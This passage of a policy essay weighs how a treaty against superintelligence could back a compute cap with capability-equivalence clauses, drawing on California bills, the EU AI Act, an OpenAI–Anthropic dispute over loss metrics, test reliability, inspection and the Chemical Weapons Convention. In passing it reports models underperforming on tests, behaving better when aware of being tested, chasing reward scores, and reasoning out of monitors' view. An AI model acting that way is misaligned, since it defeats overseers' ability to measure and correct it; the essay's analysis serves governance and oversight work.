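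Later versions of SB 1047 dropped the performance clause and relied on updating the compute threshold instead. Under amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a state body would reset the threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. The bill as passed kept that division, according to Inside Global Tech. Industry also objected to this approach, with NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) arguing that the agency would have only ambiguous guidance for redefining a covered model. The change had therefore shifted the vagueness to the updating process, where someone would still have to judge how far methods had advanced.

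Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The performance clause would have answered this objection only for small models with strong general performance.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. Wiener's office says the bill codifies safety commitments that companies had made voluntarily. It became law in September 2025. SB 53 has no equivalence clause and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

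SB 53 addresses capability only through developers' own documents. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments under which developers would include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeded them. Each company therefore chooses its own thresholds and reports on itself. This arrangement can work for a transparency law, but it would be a poor basis for a ban because developers would have an incentive to set their thresholds high.

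### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a regulator's power to designate models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or impact equivalent" to these, as the provisional agreement reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act* puts it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though its provider can argue that it is an exception. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale harms, but they may still train and sell the models.

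The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A mix of criteria is harder to game than one score, because a developer can't avoid designation by making a model do badly on a single test. But it also allows the Commission to designate a mediocre model because very many people use it, which makes sense for a market regulator but much less for a treaty against superintelligence.

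The Act's standard also rises as the best models improve. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model as good as last year's best may no longer meet it. A treaty that copied this definition would allow more capable models every time someone found a better method.

There is no public sign that the Commission had used the equivalence power by early December 2026. It has had little need to, because the presumption already covers the leading models, which are above 10^25 FLOP. The rules for general-purpose models are also very new. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no designated model and notes that the 60-member scientific panel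 had only recently held its first meeting.

A treaty would need a power over finished models similar to the European Commission's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

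The 10^25 figure may also change. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". The EU still has to update the figure even though it has the power to designate equivalent models.

The procedure gives providers some protection against arbitrary decisions. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider request reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and the provider must give new reasons. Six months would be a long wait for a harmless product if designation meant a ban, so a treaty would probably need a faster appeal.

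### The timing argument

One could object that a capability clause always comes too late to stop anyone from training a system. The argument goes as follows:

1. A ban on training must bind before training starts.
2. Nobody knows a system's capability until after training.
3. So a capability clause can govern possession, deployment or continued training, but not the decision to start.

A legal ban doesn't have to rest on facts known beforehand. Laws against polluting a river, for example, forbid a result and leave factory owners to judge the risk. SB 1047 initially took a similar approach. Its April text told developers not to start training a covered model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that the model's hazardous capabilities could cause critical harm, so the ban depended on a forecast. That ban doesn't seem to have lasted. The amendments that the Assembly committee described in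 mid-June required precautions before training, but the prohibition applied to use and release.

Forbidding a result works less well when the treaty aims to prevent a system from ever existing. Penalties may deter a careful developer, but they don't remove copies of a system that a careless developer has already made.

The industry coalition called California's bill a "catch-22" because developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had found it safe. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could make such a finding. Most probably couldn't, but they could still train if they first put safeguards in place, including the ability to shut the model down. That is a good reply for a law that regulates training, but under a ban, a developer who couldn't show in advance that a model would stay below the capability limit would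 have no other way to train it.

The MIRI drafters preferred capability limits but settled for a compute cap because they accept that nobody knows a model's capability beforehand. Compute can be known beforehand because developers plan it, and a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* relies on this to justify early notification in the EU.

Forecasts are one possible reply to the timing argument. Wiener noted in a statement to the Senate committee that average performance is predictably related to training compute, while performance on any individual task is less predictable. An equivalence clause based on a broad score requires a forecast of only average performance. A ban on a named ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, requires a forecast for that particular task, so the timing argument is a stronger objection to such absolute bans.

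Even the average may not be predictable enough. At Ho and colleagues' k, a forecasting error of 0.2 points corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute. The efficient run in the worked example finishes only 0.22 points above the line, so a forecaster could easily fail to predict that it would cross. A developer with a new method would also have to extrapolate from small pilot runs. If the largest efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, forecasts based on pilots will underestimate the finished model's capability. Forecasts are therefore more reliable for familiar methods, where the compute cap already works well, than for the new methods that make a backstop necessary.

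Testing models during training is a more promising reply. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a training run. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires parties to hand over checkpoints on request for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An equivalence clause would give the draft's agency a definite point at which to pause a run.

If capability during the efficient run follows the same logarithmic formula, the model crosses the line after using a fraction e^(−0.22/0.168), or 27%, of its compute. On a thousand H100s, this happens about five days into a run of eighteen or nineteen days. If testing takes a week and training continues meanwhile, the run is about two-thirds complete before inspectors have the result. The clause would work much better if training had to stop while inspectors tested a checkpoint, though frequent stops would be expensive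 for everyone else.

Real training is less predictable than this formula. Scores can jump late in a run, and reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the main training stage, can add a lot more capability. An early checkpoint could therefore pass even if the finished model would fail, so inspectors would have to keep testing through every later stage.

The timing argument is mostly right about the decision to start training, at least for developers using unfamiliar methods. But the ban also covers "continued training", so if it takes effect a quarter of the way through a run, it can still prevent the finished system. This requires inspectors to know about the run, which they do because of a FLOP threshold for reporting. If the compute needed to reach the reference score falls sixfold each year, a run that reaches it would drop below the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in about two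 and a half years, and nobody would be collecting its checkpoints even though the capability clause would still apply.

### The four cases

The table adapts each form to a 10^24 cap. The expected-performance column uses SB 1047's wording, and the last column assumes an authority with powers like the Commission's.

| Case | Named ability | Measured equivalence | Expected performance | Designation |
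|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient run | Only if the model has it | Yes, from about a quarter of the way through | Yes, if the company could expect the gain | Possible |
| Divided run | Only if the model has it | Narrowly, once the halves are merged | Yes, if the halves count as one model | Possible |
| Different method | Only if the system has it | Yes, if testers allow enough running time | No | Doubtful |
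| Surprise | Only if the model has it | Yes, once someone tests it | No | Possible after discovery |

Equivalence clauses are designed to cover the efficient run, and they apply even though the company's motive is innocent. The company might still have a fair complaint, because people may keep using the large models that predate the treaty, while the clause would stop the company from making a cheaper version of something anyone can download.

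An exemption like SB 1047's, for models no more capable than existing harmless ones, would address this complaint. But in a treaty it could nullify the clause, because many models from before the treaty already score above the capability threshold. The better reason to stop the company is that its method would spread, and other developers could use it at the full 10^24 FLOP or improve it further.

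The clause is much less effective against the divided run. With 2025 methods, a model trained on 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would score about 1.30, only 0.05 above the line. That gap equals the margin for measurement error, so the managers could plausibly dispute the result. Each half would score about 1.18 and stay outside the clause until someone merged the halves. A specific rule that adds together the compute of the two runs would need no capability test.

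To cover a system assembled from existing models without new training, the clause must apply to "systems" and not just trained models. It must also fix how much computation testers may use, because a system that gains its ability from very long computation could score poorly when run for an hour but very well when run for a week. SB 1047 treated a model combined with other software as a derivative of the original model, which would leave an assembled system without a compute figure of its own. The EU's designation power also fits badly, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, and the assembled system involved no new training. The Commission could perhaps designate one of the system's component models because of the tools that model uses.

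In the surprise case, the hospital supplier, using ordinary 2025 methods, would expect a score of about 1.08, well below the line. No sensible forecast would have given it reason to stop the run. SB 1047 had a useful rule for this kind of mistake. A developer who wrongly but in good faith found a model safe still complied with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until the other requirements were met. A treaty could give the supplier the same protection and have the agency take custody of the model.

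But the protection would need to come with a duty to test every declared model on general tasks, including models sold for one narrow use. If the supplier's obligations began only when it learned of the capability, it would have a good reason not to test for it.

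## Whether capability can be measured well enough to enforce

A capability backstop works only if someone can turn "as capable as" into a finding that a government will accept even when the finding goes against it. A measure that supports such findings has to meet four requirements:

- Rival states can agree on it in advance, and each gets the same result when it runs the test.
- A given score means the same thing years later.
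- Developers can't cheaply obtain whatever score suits them.
- Higher scores go with greater danger, at least roughly.

Training compute is easy to agree on and fairly hard to fake, but the same 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. Measuring capability directly avoids this problem but creates others.

One problem with enforcing a capability limit is that developers would want their models to look weak. Test designers are less used to this, because companies usually want high scores and designers have spent years guarding against inflated ones. A model can look weak simply because nobody tried very hard to get a good result out of it.

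### OpenAI's case for perplexity

In late 2026, two of the companies that such a limit would bind argued in public about what it should measure. On 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a metric that developers could share. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_N,

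perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, for a perplexity of about 1.8. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.15 and 0.60, and the companies publish their figures as losses.

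According to the fullest account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese), Pachocki favours loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling the way ordinary tests do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it that early matters for a treaty because inspectors would have a result while there was still time to stop the run.

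Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until they reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal specifies neither a first limit nor a starting date. But in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and admits to not knowing what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model is already at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the rate METR fitted to the months after February 2026, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, and international negotiations rarely settle anything that fast.

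Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, which they see as a reason both to keep building it and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The essay mentions perplexity as a possible standard. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

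That criticism is harsh, but the essay does set a limit relative to people while measuring capability by loss, and no value of loss corresponds to human ability. A loss of 0.70 describes how well a model predicts a sample of OpenAI's code. Nobody can tell from it how the finished system would compare with a person at running a laboratory or a company.

The scores are also not yet comparable between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

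The choice of text is a harder problem, because no rival could check scores on OpenAI's private code. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, in languages and subjects that China and the United States both considered fair, and someone would have to keep the text secret. Small samples also lead to disputes. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

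### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, giving the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The table gives some of the figures behind his argument, as reported by 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses can't be compared because each company uses its own data and units.

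| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

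Kaplan is right to object that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, two versions of Anthropic's Sonnet have equal loss, but one scores 10.5 points higher than the other.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the size of each training adjustment shrinks towards the end of pretraining, train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format that the model handles badly. None of this need weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To get a poor score on a composite index, a developer would have to make the product worse or lie about it, and auditors can catch lies more easily.

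The comparison seems to favour composite indices a little too much. Commercial pressure protects the index only if inspectors test the version that people use. Anthropic's strongest model in November was internal and scored almost seven points higher than any model it sold, so customers would not have noticed if inspectors had received a weaker one. Inspectors would need to check that the tested model's parameters match those running in the data centre.

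The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored worst at 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best at 2.67. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.

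This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour. There is also a risk in the other direction, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors that read this reasoning less information.

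These objections are somewhat weaker when a loss limit backs up a cap on total training FLOP, because a developer stopped at the loss limit couldn't compensate with unlimited reinforcement learning. More efficient reinforcement learning could still raise capability without breaching either limit.

Anthropic's disclosures about training compute gave treaty drafters more reason to want a backstop. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, and Kaplan adds that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above that figure. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 instead.

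Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a composite score taken after all training. Companies would also track how well models evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. This is sensible for companies that want to pace themselves, but a treaty that adopted several measures would need a rule for when they give conflicting results. The two companies took opposite sides on the main measure even though both want to slow down, and rival governments would begin with much larger disagreements.

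### Why tests wear out, and when it matters

Ordinary tests don't stay useful for long. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

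ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve, saturated much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

The statistical model behind most composite scores explains what goes wrong. In the version used by Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b is

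P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and two models whose abilities differ by one unit. On a question that exactly matches the weaker one, they succeed 50% and 73% of the time, an obvious difference. On a question five units easier, they succeed 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and a test of a hundred such questions would hardly ever separate them. Questions that are far too hard fail in the same way.

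Benchmarks wearing out is a serious problem for OpenAI's evolving limits, which would always need tests at the frontier, but much less so for an equivalence clause with a fixed reference year. If the limit stays at the capability that 10^24 FLOP could produce in 2025, testers need questions of about that difficulty, and it doesn't matter that newer models get them all right. An old exam like MMLU may serve this purpose better than ARC-AGI-3, on which the reference models would probably all have scored near zero. The agency should also keep working copies of the reference models so it can run them on new questions when old ones leak. A leak would mostly cause false alarms, since a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is.

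Even with a fixed line, a model's score depends on the test conditions. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so Astra looks weaker than Fable under those conditions. If a treaty had set its line at 80%, the choice of setup alone would have decided whether Astra was legal.

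A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of the model. This includes giving it better instructions, tools and scaffolds (software that lets a model act in steps). Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats the effect as large enough to need separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Models may also underperform when tested, for reasons that testers can't always detect. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than a high score is that it can.

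A treaty could reduce the gap by fixing a generous testing budget and counting the best result anyone obtains within it. The reference models would need the same treatment. If testers run a new model with 2028 tools and compare it with the reference models' scores from 2025 tools, they may ban it because the tools improved. If they retest the old models with the new tools, the reference score rises and the clause permits more. A drafter who wants to hold total capability constant should freeze the old scores, but better tools will then use up part of what the treaty allows.

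### Composite indices and task length

Combining many tests makes a score less dependent on any one of them and seems to make results easier to reproduce. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index scores o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149, while Epoch AI scores them at 142.7 and 147.1. The two versions share much of their method, so their agreement is not fully independent, but rival states could probably accept a difference of about two points.

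Uncertainty within a single version is larger. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, so this interval spans about six months of progress. If the limit were 152, a state accused of allowing a model that scored 154 could reasonably reply that the score doesn't prove the model exceeded the limit.

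The choice of tests also affects how much progress is measured. In the April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. The fourth had not. It was an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A government negotiating over a treaty index would have reason to favor tests on which its own companies do poorly.

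METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person takes to do the task. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of about six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve hours two months later. Diplomats can understand "half of all one-day tasks" without knowing statistics. The scale also reflects danger better than exam scores do, because a system that works alone for weeks gives people fewer chances to intervene.

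Time horizons are expensive to measure on long tasks. To set a threshold at one month, someone must find tasks that take skilled people a month and pay people to do them. METR (2026) has published notes on the limits of time horizons and on how much scaffolds affect them, and has corrected an error in its modelling. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A threshold fixed at a 2025 level would be easier to test, because the tasks near it are short and testers have already timed people on many of them.

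### Connecting a score to a danger

None of these measures shows directly that a system is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Similarly, a model that scores 160 on a composite index is better than one that scores 150, but no theory connects either score with the ability to escape human control.

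Threat simulations measure danger more directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Testers compare the two groups' success rates.

Such experiments need many participants. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the model might have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3 to 17. An agency could do this for a few models a year, but not for every monitored run. The two superpowers would also have to share details of biological attack simulations with each other's inspectors. The experiment measures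 how much a model helps human attackers, while the draft treaties mainly aim to prevent a system that would be dangerous by itself.

Under an equivalence clause, no one has to show that each system is dangerous, because the parties have already judged that anything above a certain level of general capability is too risky to allow. This makes enforcement easier, but many of the systems it stops will be harmless.

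### What error rates do to enforcement

Even an accurate test produces many false accusations when few runs break the rule. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 runs, and 20 of them exceed the capability line. The test correctly flags 18 of those 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). Only 18 of the 67 flagged runs, about 27%, actually exceed the line. The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions, with runs rounded to whole numbers.

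| Assumption | Runs flagged | Real | Share real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 67 | 18 | 27% | 2 |
| Weak elicitation, so the test catches only 60% | 61 | 12 | 20% | 8 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 28 | 18 | 65% | 2 |
| Only 2 runs exceed the line | 52 | 2 | 3% | 0 |
| A second independent test must confirm each flag | 19 | 16 | 87% | 4 |
| A flag from either of two independent tests is enough | 115 | 20 | 17% | 0 |

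The case with only two violations is the difficult one because a successful treaty would produce it. If nearly everyone complies, nearly every accusation will be false, and governments will learn to dismiss them.

A second test helps a great deal, but the 87% figure assumes that the two tests err independently. If both underestimate a model because nobody has worked out how to use it well, the second adds little. The last two rows also show that when measures are combined, as Kaplan suggests, requiring all of them to agree protects developers, while acting on any one protects everyone else.

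A uniform 5% false-alarm rate is probably too pessimistic, since most monitored runs would be far below the threshold. A run of 10^22 FLOP using familiar methods would almost never score as high as a reference model trained with a hundred times as much compute. False alarms would occur mostly among the larger and more efficient runs, where inspectors could concentrate their second tests.

Given these numbers, a flag should probably lead to a pause and another test rather than an immediate finding of breach. If each pause lasted a week, the 49 harmless runs flagged in the original example would lose 49 weeks of training in total. But the test also missed two runs, and because a finished model can spread by copying, a single miss may matter more than all the delays.

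### What inspectors would need to see

To count chips, inspectors need access to a building and its records, and they can check serial numbers, power use and running time without learning much about what the chips are being used for. Testing capability requires access to the model itself, and the results are more reliable with more access.

| Check | What inspectors need | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
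| Chips and hours | Entry to the site, chip inventories, power records | How much computing capacity a country has, and where |
| Loss on an agreed text | The probabilities the model gives to each token | How far pretraining has advanced |
| Score on standard tests | Use of the finished system with agreed tools and running time | The system's strengths, and the test questions to whoever runs the machines |
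| Score after thorough elicitation | The parameters, or control over them, permission to train further, and weeks of expert work | Potentially the model itself and the methods behind it |

Even the second row is sensitive. Pachocki notes that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The last row is a much greater concern because a stolen set of parameters is a working copy of the model, so theft during an inspection could spread the system the treaty was meant to contain.

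A recent assessment within one country shows some of the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR had deep access to Anthropic for the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

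METR reached a view despite the redactions, but it could not show readers why they should share it. Under a treaty, the rival government is in the readers' position. A Chinese inspector who concludes that an American model exceeds the capability limit has to convince Beijing and then Washington, and may be unable to take any of the evidence out of the building. Chip counts are much easier to prove to others, because satellite images, sales records and electricity data can support them from outside.

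States could protect a model's parameters fairly well by testing on the developer's own site, with inspectors from both sides present and machines that have no outside connection. The agency could bring its secret questions on sealed hardware and take away only a score. These restrictions would also make thorough elicitation harder, since experts usually need to experiment for weeks with tools of their own choosing, and weaker elicitation would cause the test to miss more runs.

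### Checking the process instead

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, published in two parts by Just Security in November 2026, that inspectors can verify a developer's process even when they can't verify a model's capability. Inspectors could check whether a company ran the required tests, spent the agreed effort on them, kept the records and stopped when a result reached the agreed level. These are questions of fact, so rival inspectors could agree on the answers without agreeing on what a score of 154 means. They would also need to see far less of the model.

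Some steps Anthropic has proposed or taken would suit this approach. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next frontier model, and suggested that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Inspectors could check the delay from chip activity and the waiting period from access logs.

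Process duties would also help with two of the four cases under the 10^24 cap. The managers of the divided run would have to describe their project truthfully, so inspectors could treat the false description as a breach without measuring anything. The hospital supplier would commit an offence if it skipped the general tests, even if its medical model turned out to be ordinary.

The developer of the efficient run could test honestly, report promptly and pause on request, and still have a model equal to one trained with five times the permitted compute. Someone must then decide whether the company may finish or keep the model, and that decision depends on the score. Process rules can make the score more trustworthy by governing how the company obtained it. Good process can be enough for a safety law, but a ban still requires that decision. Process rules also reach only developers the agency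 knows about. A company that assembles a system from existing models declares no training, so inspectors will not ask for its records unless the treaty extends the duty to test beyond training runs.

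## How the Chemical Weapons Convention bans by purpose

A treaty can avoid using a capability score by banning things according to their purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does through its general purpose criterion. The convention entered into force in 1997, and 193 states have joined it.

### The definition in Article II

Article II(1)(a) of the convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Both quotations are from the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention.

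The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. The definition includes chlorine, many pesticides and most anaesthetics. The Convention treats all of these as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a purpose it permits.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, so a government that holds one without such a purpose is in breach even if nobody finds a plan for hostile use. If the Convention had instead banned chemicals intended for hostile use, an accuser would have to show such a plan.

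Because of the condition about types and quantities, a holder can't justify having a chemical just by naming a peaceful purpose. A defence laboratory may make a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but twenty tonnes would be far more than it needs for that. The type of chemical can also show that a stated purpose is false, for instance if a supposed pesticide is too deadly for any farm worker to handle. Inspectors can weigh and analyse chemicals, so they can judge the holder's intention partly from physical evidence. The condition helps much less with chlorine, because industry uses so much of it that almost any quantity is consistent with some peaceful use.

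The rest of Article II(1) uses a narrower test for munitions and equipment, which count as chemical weapons only if they were "specifically designed" for use in chemical attacks. Since the definition covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately", a shell designed to spread sarin is a chemical weapon even when empty.

For factories, the drafters returned to numerical thresholds. A plant is a chemical weapons production facility if anyone has designed, built or used it since 1946 for the final stage of making certain listed agents, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants are exempt if their capacity is below one tonne, or if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of output. An ordinary chlorine works falls outside the definition because the peaceful uses of chlorine far exceed one tonne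 a year. Article II therefore combines a broad standard for substances with fairly precise rules for the buildings that states must declare and then destroy or convert.

Article II(9) sets out the permitted purposes in four groups:

- Industry, agriculture, research and medicine, along with "other peaceful purposes".
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing masks and antidotes.
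- Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may use a poisonous rocket fuel for its thrust.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The article defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. It does not define law enforcement. Article I(5), reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre, forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare", so police may use the same tear gas that would be unlawful in an attack on a trench.

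Negotiators came close to agreement on riot control agents only in the last week of talks, according to the chairman's commentary in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Police around the world used these agents, but the chairman feared that armies would develop them into a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons, blurring where chemical warfare began. The compromise addressed the use of these agents in war but did not settle the limits of their use in law enforcement.

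### What the Schedules are for

The convention's Annex on Chemicals lists toxic chemicals and precursors in three Schedules, but whether a chemical is legal depends on its purpose. An OPCW guide to the Schedules explains that they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's place on a Schedule determines who must declare it and how closely inspectors look at it.

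The first three rows below draw on the guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals* and in the *Annexure on Chemicals* published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The last row covers factories whose products are not on any Schedule.

| Group | Why a chemical belongs there | Examples | Routine verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or a high risk, for example from a structure close to a listed agent | Sarin, sulphur mustard | Strict limits, including one tonne in total per country, and inspection |
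| Schedule 2 | A significant risk from its toxicity, or a role in the last steps of making a listed agent | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Declaration and inspection of larger producers, processors and users |
| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon or another risk, combined with large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declaration and lighter inspection of larger producers |
| Other organic chemicals | No individual listing | Many ordinary industrial products | Declaration by sites making over 200 tonnes a year, or by plants making over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

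The rules in the last row were the hardest to negotiate. Some delegations wanted no inspections beyond Schedule 3, while others wanted a system that covered either many factories lightly or a few thoroughly. The chairman proposed requiring simple declarations from a wide range of factories and delaying their inspection until the fourth year after the convention took effect. The aim was to build confidence without interfering much in legitimate business.

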